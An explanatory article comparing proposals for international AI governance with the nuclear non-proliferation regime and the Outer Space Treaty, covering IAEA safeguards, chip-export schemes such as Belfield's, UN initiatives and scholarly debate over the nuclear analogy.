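# AI governance compared with the international regimes for nuclear materials and outer space

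## How do the nuclear and outer space regimes work?

International AI governance is the attempt by states to agree on common rules for artificial intelligence, particularly its most capable systems. Many proposals for such rules borrow from two bodies of Cold War international law, the nuclear and outer space regimes. In international relations, a "regime" is the set of treaties, bodies, rules and habits by which states jointly govern a subject. The nuclear regime rests on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and on the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which states founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that it stays peaceful. The space regime rests on the 1967 Outer Space Treaty.

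The two treaties opened for signature less than eighteen months apart, and the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia are depositaries for both. Both deal with dual-use technology, which has peaceful and military applications. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a rocket that lifts a weather satellite differs little from one that carries a warhead. But the drafters took nearly opposite approaches. The nuclear negotiators built a system for counting a physical material, while the space negotiators set out principles and made every state responsible for what its agencies and companies do in outer space.

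### How a company makes a frontier AI model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. To make one, a company first assembles compute, the processing power of specialised chips, by linking tens of thousands of chips or more in data centres. It then trains the model, which is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that start out random. Engineers feed the model text, images and other data. The model predicts what comes next, and software measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. This goes on for weeks or months, over trillions of words. In a further round of training, the company rewards answers that people rate well and correct solutions to tasks such as programming problems. This turns a predictor of text into an assistant, or into an agent that can work through a long job by itself. The finished weights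 are stored in a file. Anyone with access can copy the file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Finally, the company deploys the model. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests, so that they can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. Others publish the weights, after which nobody can recall them.

### The bargain in the NPT

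The NPT sorts its parties into two classes. Article IX (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five parties that qualify, according to the IAEA, are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and a later nuclear test cannot change that status.

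Most of the treaty is an exchange between these classes. The non-nuclear-weapon states promise in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and the five promise in Article I not to hand any over or help others build them. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges those with the means to share equipment, materials and knowledge, especially with developing countries. Also in return, Article VI commits each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. This binds everyone, but only the five have recognised arsenals to negotiate away. The article sets no deadline, and no agency has the job of checking compliance with it.

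Nearly every state has accepted these terms. UN Geneva (2026) counts 191 ratifications, still including North Korea's, although it announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. A party that wants to leave must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, and state the "extraordinary events" that have jeopardised its supreme interests. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iranian members of parliament debated leaving.

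The treaty is much harder to amend than to leave. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors. In practice, the parties meet every five years to review how the treaty is working. The latest review conference closed in May 2026 without consensus (United Nations, 2026).

### How safeguards work, step by step

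Only the promise of the non-nuclear-weapon states is subject to inspection. Article III requires each of them to accept safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The system tracks material because getting it is the main obstacle to building a bomb. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a state has to run large, specialised plants to get either one. The safeguards therefore cover all uranium, thorium and plutonium in a state's peaceful activities, whether on its territory or under its control elsewhere.

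To begin nuclear safeguards, a state concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, sets up a national office to account for its nuclear material, and declares that material and the design of every facility that handles it. Inspectors then check the facilities against the declared designs, because an undeclared pipe or door could make every later check useless.

From then on each facility keeps books, much as a bank does. The operator records every receipt, shipment, gain and loss, and the state forwards the figures to IAEA headquarters in Vienna. At intervals, typically once a year, the operator measures everything physically present. For each accounting area the two sets of figures go into one equation:

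MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of additions, Y the sum of removals, and PE the physical inventory at the end. In a power station, where inspectors can count the fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero. In a plant that dissolves spent fuel or presses powder, it almost never is, because instruments have errors and some material sticks to the equipment. Inspectors must then judge whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty alone is 80 kg.

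The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is the approximate amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, a fissile isotope, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. Because this figure counts only the isotope, it corresponds to about 28 kg of uranium at 90 per cent enrichment and 125 kg at 20 per cent. Both significant quantities allow for losses in manufacture, so they are larger than the smallest amount that could explode. Inspectors use them as targets for how much missing material they must be able to notice. Even with a respectable 1 per cent error, the imaginary plant above has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

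The IAEA therefore supplements its calculations by putting seals on containers and equipment, so that opening them leaves a trace, and by installing cameras in places such as storage ponds and loading bays. If the seal is intact and the footage shows no movement, the inspectors do not need to measure the contents again.

During a routine inspection, IAEA inspectors compare the operator's books with the state's reports, count and weigh items, take radiation readings, check the seals, collect the camera data, and send samples to a laboratory. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 such verification activities at more than 1,300 facilities.

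### What the accounts miss

These checks test whether a state's declaration is true, but they do much less to show that it is complete. A state that wants a bomb may well prefer building a second, secret plant to stealing from the declared one. After inspectors uncovered such a hidden programme in Iraq in 1991, the IAEA and its members drew up the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text dates from 1997. A state that accepts it reports not only its nuclear material but also its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, manufacture of centrifuge parts and exports of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often at a day's notice, and swab surfaces for traces of past work, which are very hard to clean away.

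The Additional Protocol is voluntary. As of 30 June 2025, the IAEA counted 191 states with some type of safeguards agreement in force, 144 of which also had an Additional Protocol. The number of NPT ratifications is also 191, but this is a coincidence, as the two lists of states differ. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* names four states without a comprehensive agreement in force at the end of 2024: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan.

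The protocol affects what the IAEA is willing to conclude about a country. According to a table from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, the IAEA concluded for 2024 that *all* nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. For another 61, it reached that conclusion only for declared material, because it was still searching for undeclared material. None of the 45 states with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol received the broader conclusion. Thirty-one received the narrower one, and the IAEA drew no conclusion for the other 14 because they still use an old form of agreement, meant for countries with very little nuclear material, that suspends most of the usual checks. So the IAEA did not rule out hidden material that year in well over half of the states under comprehensive safeguards. This reflects how much access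 and time the broader conclusion requires, and is not evidence of cheating.

By design, inspection is also lightest in the countries with the most weapons-related activity. The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. They offer some facilities voluntarily, and JAEA's table shows the IAEA drew conclusions on a total of ten selected facilities across all five countries. India, Israel and Pakistan have agreements that cover only particular items or sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

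### Suppliers, governors and the Security Council

The treaty restricts exports as well as requiring inspections. Article III forbids every party to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material will be under safeguards. The treaty does not list this equipment, so exporting countries wrote their own lists. The best-known group of exporters is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed after India's 1974 nuclear test and now has 48 member governments. Its guidelines are political commitments that each member implements through its own export licences. They generally require the buying country to accept comprehensive safeguards, so a state that wants foreign reactors has a commercial reason to let inspectors in.

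IAEA inspectors who find a problem report it to the Director General, who reports to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 states. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), 13 seats go to nations with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms with regional balance in mind. The Board also chooses the Director General by a two-thirds majority, subject to the General Conference's approval. It can ask for more information before it acts. For example, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board requested a full assessment of possible undeclared material in Iran by spring 2025 at the latest.

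If the Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran after the exposure of a secret programme in 2002. The IAEA can withhold its technical help but, as Wasil and colleagues stress, it cannot punish anyone. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, and any of its five permanent members, which are also the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, can veto such a decision.

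### The principles of the Outer Space Treaty

Space has no comparable chain. The Outer Space Treaty has seventeen articles and sets up no organisation. It grew out of a declaration that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1963, according to *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, a summary by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA). The full text is in the United Nations' (2002) collection of space treaties.

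Article I opens space to every state "without discrimination of any kind" and says that its exploration and use must benefit all countries, whatever their level of development. Article II bars states from acquiring the Moon or any other part of outer space, whether by claiming, using or occupying it.

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty prohibits states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or stationing them anywhere else in space. It also prohibits military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies. It does not prohibit conventional weapons in Earth orbit. The treaty does not define a weapon of mass destruction, and Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, considers it unsettled whether a nuclear missile may pass through space on its way to a target.

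Article VI is the clause that matters most for AI proposals. It makes states internationally responsible for national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out, and it requires private operators to have "authorization and continuing supervision" from their state. Under international law, a government is ordinarily responsible for its own organs and for people who act on its instructions, but not for a private firm's conduct unless the government has failed in some duty of its own. In space, von der Dunk writes in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law*, states are "uniquely, directly, and comprehensively responsible" for private actors under their control. What a company must do to obtain a licence depends on each state's own space law, according to Aoki, Jah and Hobe in *Authorization of Space Activities*.

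Under Article VII, a state that launches an object, pays for the launch, or lends its territory or facilities to it is liable for the damage the object does to other parties. Under Article IX, states are to act with "due regard" for one another's interests. A state that has reason to think its planned activity could harmfully interfere with other states' activities must consult those states first, but it does not need their consent.

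Article XII comes closest to providing for inspection. It opens stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other parties, on a basis of reciprocity and after reasonable notice. It does not give access to satellites in Earth orbit, or to launch pads or factories on the ground, where inspectors might find a forbidden weapon before it was used.

### Rescue, liability and registration

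Three later conventions expand on parts of the treaty. The Rescue Agreement of 1968 requires states to help astronauts in distress, return them promptly, and give back stray space objects when the launching state asks.

Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state's liability for damage caused by its space objects depends on where the damage happens. If a space object harms people or property on the ground, or an aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay whether or not it was careless. If it hits another state's spacecraft in space, the launching state pays only if it, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault. Nobody has agreed on what counts as careful conduct in orbit, and Sandler concludes that fault is next to impossible to prove in practice.

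An injured person's government presents the claim to the launching state through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage. If a year of talks brings no settlement, either side can demand a three-member commission. The commission's award is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound; otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith. The convention does not cover the launching state's own citizens, who have to rely on their national law.

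Under the Registration Convention of 1975, each launching state keeps a registry of the objects it sends into orbit and tells the UN Secretary-General who launched each object, when and from where, its basic orbit, and its "general function". The UN's register is open to everyone. But states only have to report this information "as soon as practicable", they don't need UN approval to launch, and their descriptions of an object's function can be very vague. States outside the convention can report their satellites under a 1961 General Assembly resolution, as UNOOSA notes.

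Fewer states have joined the space treaties with more specific duties. COPUOS's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025) lists 116 parties to the Outer Space Treaty at 1 January 2025, 100 each to the rescue and liability agreements, and 76 to the Registration Convention. Malaysia has since joined the Outer Space Treaty and the Registration Convention, according to its delegate in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. A fifth agreement, from 1979, would have made the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind. It has 17 parties, and Sandler finds that no spacefaring power ratified it.

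### A committee and a register, but no inspectors

The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which dates from 1958, looks after the space regime. It is a forum for discussion and drafting. It has 110 member states and takes every decision by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, reports that in June 2026 it could not even adopt the report of its own session. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, can vote. Sandler points out that the treaty's parties have no meeting of their own, which leaves nobody with the standing task of settling what the treaty's words mean. Even "outer space" has no agreed lower boundary, though states have managed without one since 1967. Von der Dunk writes that some national laws put it at an altitude of 100 km, while the United States has opposed fixing any altitude, arguing that new technology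 might soon make it awkward.

The outer space regime has no inspectors. States learn about one another's activities from the register, voluntary reports, and their own radars and telescopes. The Registration Convention explicitly relies on this tracking by requiring parties with tracking facilities to help, as far as feasible, a state that cannot identify an object that has damaged it. The lack of inspectors matters less for rocket launches, which are conspicuous, than it would for centrifuges, which can be hidden in a basement. Anyone who borrows from these regimes to govern AI has to determine whether training a model is closer to a launch or to a hidden centrifuge hall in how easily other states can detect it.

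| | Nuclear regime | Space regime |
|---|---|---|
| **What it controls** | Nuclear material, the plants that make and use it, and exports of specialised equipment | Activities in outer space; weapons of mass destruction in orbit; claims to territory |
| **Whom it binds** | States. Non-nuclear-weapon states carry nearly all the inspection duties; the five recognised nuclear powers volunteer some facilities | States, on equal terms, which must authorise and supervise their companies |
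| **How it checks** | Declarations, material accounts, seals, cameras and IAEA inspections; wider access under the Additional Protocol | National licensing, a public register and states' own tracking; visits only on the Moon and other celestial bodies |
| **What follows a breach** | The IAEA's Board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions, subject to veto | Consultation and diplomatic protest; compensation claims between states if there is damage |

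## Who wants to govern AI on these models, and what would they copy?

Most people who take the nuclear regime as a model for AI want an international agency that inspects AI developers much as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. Some also want a version of the NPT's export rule, which would bar countries that refuse inspection from buying the best chips. Fewer people favor the Outer Space Treaty as a model, and they like it mainly because Cold War rivals agreed on it early and kept it short.

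### An inspecting agency

The idea of an IAEA for AI predates ChatGPT. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, cites his own August 2021 article arguing for an "International AI Agency". Far more influential people took up the idea in 2023. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that three OpenAI leaders called for an oversight body similar to the IAEA. In June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed a global AI watchdog on the same model.

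Supporters like the IAEA because it does several jobs at once. In the works that Hatz reviewed, they mention promoting safe use, setting standards, doing technical research, carrying out inspections, and getting states to cooperate. A country without an AI industry would gain little from an agency that only policed AI, but it might have a reason to join one that also spread the benefits.

The comparison has since entered the race to succeed Guterres, whose term runs to the end of 2026. Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga, called for AI regulation in an interview that AFP carried on 16 September 2026 and Digital Journal (2026) ran under the headline *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*. According to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she said that humanity's most important tasks were to give up nuclear weapons and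 to make sure that AI is regulated, and that the United States and China had to reach an agreement on the technology. She described no agency, treaty or technical limit. Regulating AI like nuclear weapons is also an ambiguous standard, since the NPT has one set of rules for five states and another for everyone else, which A-Baki presumably does not want for AI.

Arab News' *Who are the candidates running for UN secretary-general?* (2026) lists Rafael Grossi among her rivals for the post. He is Director General of the IAEA, the usual model for a proposed AI agency. In July 2026 he told the Russian state news agency that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) quotes him as asking how anyone could put what is happening in Russia, China and the United States into one bag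 and pretend to govern it. The headline's claim that he opposes "global control" of AI is stronger than anything in the quotations. He also recommended some common criteria and working directly with the leading companies, as the IAEA does with Russia's nuclear corporation Rosatom, to obtain certain minimum guarantees. This is fairly close to the more modest proposals for an AI agency.

### Belfield's agency and chip treaty

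Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that the 2023 calls for an international agency lacked a substantive proposal. The paper proposes three layers: national regulation, an international agency that checks the regulation, and a treaty on chips that gives states a reason to tolerate the agency.

Belfield's proposal starts with national regulators. A company planning a frontier training run would notify its government, explain how it protects the model weights from theft, report its large data centres, and share the results of its safety tests. These duties would apply only above a threshold of computing used in training, which several governments had by then set at around 10²⁶ operations (an operation is a single addition or multiplication by a chip). Belfield accepts the amount of computing as an indirect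 measure of what a model can do, because developers often discover its abilities only after training, when someone could already steal the model. Over time, governments could require prior approval rather than notification, as they already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

The second layer is the International AI Agency. Belfield would give it the IAEA's double mandate, to promote the technology and to check that it stays safe, and expects it to grow out of existing bodies. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would first run their own evaluations and then pool their methods. Governments would turn the shared methods into standards at international AI summits. Monitoring would then begin with simple checks, such as whether a company has published the safety policy it promised and whether outside testers' findings agree with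 it. Remote monitoring of chips would follow, and finally visits to the largest data centres.

Belfield sees no rush to begin inspections. The IAEA's model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s, some thirteen years after the agency's founding. Companies will also worry about trade secrets, and they have some reason to think that objecting would work. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied on the same grounds against an inspection protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons. Belfield therefore suggests that inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment.

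The third layer, the "Secure Chips Agreement", adapts the NPT's export rule in Article III. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state unless the new agency had found that state compliant. He sets out four steps:

1. Members give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its transfers in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start one.
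2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, so that if a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder is responsible. Auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build security features into the chips, for example to confirm a chip's location or to prevent buyers from linking many chips together.
4. Members withhold the chips from states that stay outside the agency.

Belfield thinks this could work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot stockpile them and then leave the agreement, and because very few companies make them. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies, in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The agreement could start with those governments. Belfield would also limit it to less than 1 per cent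 of high-end chips, which is a far smaller fraction of all chips.

The agency's work resembles the nuclear regime less than the controls at the border do. IAEA safeguards are fairly narrow in scope, and inspectors can express much of what they find in kilograms, for example that 8 kg of plutonium is missing. Belfield uses "safeguards" more broadly, to include standards for risk assessment, information security and model testing. Whether a company's risk assessment was good enough is a matter of judgement, and states will argue about it.

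An AI agency of Belfield's kind would also have to start its inspections in the leading powers, where companies train frontier models, whereas the NPT requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. This might make the scheme fairer than the NPT, but it would remove the exemption that made the NPT easy for the strongest states to sign.

Belfield expects importers without strong AI regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to resent the limits in his agreement, and he expects some smuggling. He also thinks the agency would probably begin among American allies, without China. Some would call this hostile, but he argues that American export controls already cut China off from advanced chips, and that his agreement would at least let a state regain access if it can show it complies. His argument holds only as long as the ban would otherwise continue.

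Another objection is that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. He replies that the evaluations themselves should produce evidence about what the models can do. He also acknowledges that all three layers depend on frontier AI continuing to need enormous concentrations of chips. If developers found ways to train equally capable models with far less computing, or across many scattered sites, he says his proposals would be much less compelling.

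### Looser versions of the nuclear bargain

Belfield contrasts his agency with an "International AI Organisation" that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, which would certify whole jurisdictions without needing inspectors in data centres. It would check whether a country regulates its AI companies properly and leave oversight of the companies to that country. Its models are the UN bodies for civil aviation and shipping and the group of governments that sets standards against money laundering. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty has a similar arrangement, in which each state authorises and supervises its own operators, but nobody certifies the states' supervision.

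O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) is named after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology under international control. In Hatz's summary, participating states make three commitments: to regulate their own frontier developers, to share the benefits of AI widely, and to jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that stay out. The reward for joining and the penalty for staying out are the same as in Belfield's scheme.

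"NPT+", proposed by Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), assumes that advanced AI will spread to some extent, and aims to limit that spread while adding norms about use and ways to share the benefits. Hatz groups it with designs that may depend less on intrusive monitoring. That would be an advantage if monitoring turns out to be hard, but a norm about how states use AI is worth little if nobody can tell whether they are following it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also recognise that clubs led by technologically advanced states can politically divide members from everyone else even further, as critics have long said of the NPT.

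### Harding's case for a short treaty

The best-known argument from the space side is about when and how states should agree, more than what they should agree to. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, made it in *Lessons from history* (2020), an essay for Cambridge's Bennett Institute. She was answering people in AI who thought that global agreement, even on general principles, had become impossible because the great powers were too hostile and the technology too uncertain.

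She replies that both things were true in 1967, when the superpowers had recently seemed close to nuclear war and nobody had yet walked on the Moon. The superpowers still agreed in the Outer Space Treaty that space exploration was "the province of all mankind". She thinks they managed this partly because they did not try to foresee everything. She writes that the treaty's limited nature "was a feature and not a flaw", because a legal foundation was already in place when astronauts landed on the Moon two years later, and states could add to it.

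Harding concedes that the Outer Space Treaty does not help with space debris, military space forces or the growing number of private satellite companies. She says its drafters did not expect spaceflight to become so cheap, or private firms to be able to afford it, and she doubts that the treaty will last as a framework. She concedes more than she needs to about private firms, because Article VI shows that the drafters did anticipate them, at least in outline, though they left almost all the detail to national law.

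In her 2024 book *AI Needs You*, Harding credits Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson with balancing national defence against international cooperation, and she calls AI "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms". Chesterman, reviewing the book, considers this an exaggeration and notes that space was never quite a blank sheet either. Harding also uses the Outer Space Treaty to argue that ordinary citizens should help shape new technologies. Chesterman finds space a curious example for this argument. He objects that private interests now drive space exploration and that Elon Musk, also a leading figure in AI, dominates the American programme.

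This is a good objection to the argument about citizens but a weaker one to the argument about treaties, since private companies' later dominance doesn't show that states were wrong to agree on principles in 1967. It does show a difference in timing, though. When the superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty, their own governments ran their space programmes, so each could largely keep its promises by controlling itself. In AI, companies were leading before any treaty existed. By 2022, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which Chesterman cites, industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models the index tracked. Governments that signed a treaty of AI principles now would mostly be making promises about what companies will do.

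For that reason, Article VI looks more useful for AI governance than the treaty's brevity. It is the one provision designed for a state that has to answer for somebody else's rockets. Harding's essay doesn't propose an AI counterpart to it or to any other article, and some articles, such as the ban on claiming the Moon, have no obvious AI equivalent. She wants to carry over the willingness to sign something incomplete, and she thinks political leaders matter most for that. In her book, she is gloomy about the prospect, seeing in the present "neither the political will nor capacity" to lead in a way that would benefit humanity worldwide.

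### What the UN did instead

The UN has considered the nuclear model but so far has not adopted it. Its AI Advisory Body, a group of experts, published its final report in September 2024. Chesterman, the report's principal researcher, cites its paragraph 181 when he writes that there is no political appetite for anything remotely as elaborate as the IAEA. This is a judgement about what governments would accept, and it leaves open whether such an agency would be useful. It carries some weight because Chesterman had himself argued for such an agency three years before the report.

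The Advisory Body was also concerned about who gets a say. It looked at some of the most prominent international efforts on AI and found that the seven wealthy democracies of the G7 took part in all of them, while more than a hundred countries took part in none. An inspectorate run by a few chip-producing states would not give those countries a say.

UN member states were even more cautious. In March 2024 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on regulating AI, which is not binding and only "encourages" companies to obey the law. The Global Digital Compact, which members adopted later that year, asks the Secretary-General to propose a small coordinating office that would draw on existing resources, but does not mention an agency.

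Since then the UN has created two bodies. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to give all countries the same evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is meant to give every country a voice. Neither body carries out inspections. The Dialogue is more like COPUOS, the UN's committee on outer space, than the IAEA, though unlike COPUOS it has no treaty of principles to oversee.

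Guterres went further at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, when he asked states to develop, within a year, a "principles-based multilateral framework" for AI risk with independent oversight. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for the overseers. His request combines general principles from the space regime with outside checks from the nuclear one. It may not get far. The AFP report *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (The Express Tribune, 2026) calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. Meeting the deadline will also fall to Guterres's successor, whom the UN had not yet chosen.

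### How close does a comparison have to be?

Critics of these proposals usually list how AI differs from uranium. AI is a general-purpose technology consisting largely of software, companies rather than governments develop it, it changes quickly, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, accepts these differences but argues that they are less decisive than the critics think.

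Hatz reached this view by reviewing 43 works. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, using pairs of terms such as "IAEA" and "artificial intelligence", and then followed up the reference lists. She included only works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew lessons from the nuclear domain. She left out those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, made no recommendations for AI, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses such as AI weapons.

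The 43 works fall into four problem areas:

- **The early years of a powerful technology.** These works go back to the period between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first attempts at international control. Ord (2022), for instance, looks at how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will keep them well ahead of rivals.
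- **International security.** Here the subject is rivalry between states. Stafford and colleagues (2022) combine models of arms races and patent races, and find that investment in safety can sometimes raise the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.
- **Institutions and agreements.** This area contains the proposals for an IAEA for AI, along with studies of verification. Baker (2023) argues that if states act early and concentrate on chips, checking an AI treaty may become no harder than some of the nuclear verification that they have already managed.
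- **Domestic safety rules.** The models are the national regulators of nuclear power. Trout (2024) looks at nuclear liability law, which often makes the plant operator responsible for an accident, limits the amount owed and requires insurance, as a precedent for AI catastrophes.

Much of this work would still apply if AI turned out to be nothing like uranium. Liability insurance, for example, doesn't depend on the two technologies being alike. Hatz names three uses of the analogy that need only a loose likeness, one of which is to supply vocabulary. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) adapt "mutual assured destruction", the doctrine that neither side attacks because both would perish, into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states refrain from a bid for AI dominance because rivals could sabotage their data centres. Whether or not this describes the world accurately, comparing it with the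 nuclear doctrine makes it possible to say exactly how the two differ.

People also use the nuclear comparison as a warning. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it because, according to Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), it looked like a way to cement American dominance. They infer that rivals won't accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead, which is a problem for any scheme that begins with a group of American allies. Finally, the comparison can widen the range of ideas that people are willing to consider. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) show that for a few years after 1944, statesmen seriously discussed giving up national control of the bomb, which makes it harder to dismiss equally radical plans for AI.

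Hatz has a point, though the way she chose the works favours it. She included only works that examine a nuclear case in depth and then make recommendations for AI, and anyone who does both has usually found the comparison useful. Someone who studied the nuclear record, found no lessons for AI, and stopped there would not have qualified. The review is therefore good evidence of what people use the analogy for, but much weaker evidence that those uses lead to better policy. None of the 43 works could have tested that, because nobody has yet governed frontier AI on a nuclear model.

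A comparison may also push policy in a bad direction even when everyone knows it is imperfect, a harm that a list of useful functions can miss. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. She points out that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, and that in February 2025 the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". People who hear that AI is like the bomb may conclude either that the world needs inspectors or that their own country should build it first, and the second conclusion has had powerful supporters in Washington.

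Gibbons also compares who makes the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide, more or less alone, to release a model that might eventually help to harm millions of people. She finds the comparison useful insofar as it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much power. But a launch kills directly, within half an hour, whereas a released model does its damage later, through people who misuse it. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent to a public release, so a regime that copied only nuclear controls would have no rule for model releases, which may be the most important point to regulate.

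Ord observes that the history of the nuclear regime offers no direct counterfactuals, since nobody can rerun the Cold War without the NPT to see how many countries would have built the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the historical record may be biased. The same history can also support quite different advice. Grace (2015) studied the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to keep fission research secret and found limited or ambiguous success. Ord, looking at much the same years, emphasises how badly secrecy failed, and Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy can do harm by destroying the trust that cooperation needs.

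Even a single case can show that cooperation is possible. The IAEA shows that governments will, on some terms, let foreign inspectors into sensitive plants, and the Outer Space Treaty shows that bitter rivals can agree on principles for a technology they barely understand. It is much harder to tell which circumstances made this cooperation possible and whether AI shares them.

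## How well have the two regimes worked?

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as is publicly known, none keeps any in orbit. People who want to copy either regime for AI tend to credit it with the corresponding result. The nuclear regime deserves much of the credit, though probably less than its admirers give it. The space treaty's effect is harder to judge, because states may never have much wanted to do what it forbids.

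### Why so few states have the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He drew on a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might build a bomb within ten years: Australia, China, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Africa and Sweden. Carl Robichaud, who helps run the nuclear weapons programme at the grant-making organisation Longview Philanthropy, recounts this in the magazine Asterisk. Half of the listed countries built one, two of them later than McNamara expected. His prediction that many more would follow as bombs became cheaper was much less accurate.

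After India's nuclear test in 1974, the CIA counted ten more countries with the means and the motive to build nuclear weapons. Since then, only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa have built them. South Africa dismantled its six in 1989, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil in return for economic and security help. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists nine nuclear-armed states: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan.

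NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, credits the NPT and the wider system around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. This is difficult to prove, because states chose whether to join. A government that had already decided against a bomb gave up very little by signing, so the fact that many members have complied does not show that the treaty restrained them. Several governments that wanted to keep the option of building a bomb stayed out at first, including Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier.

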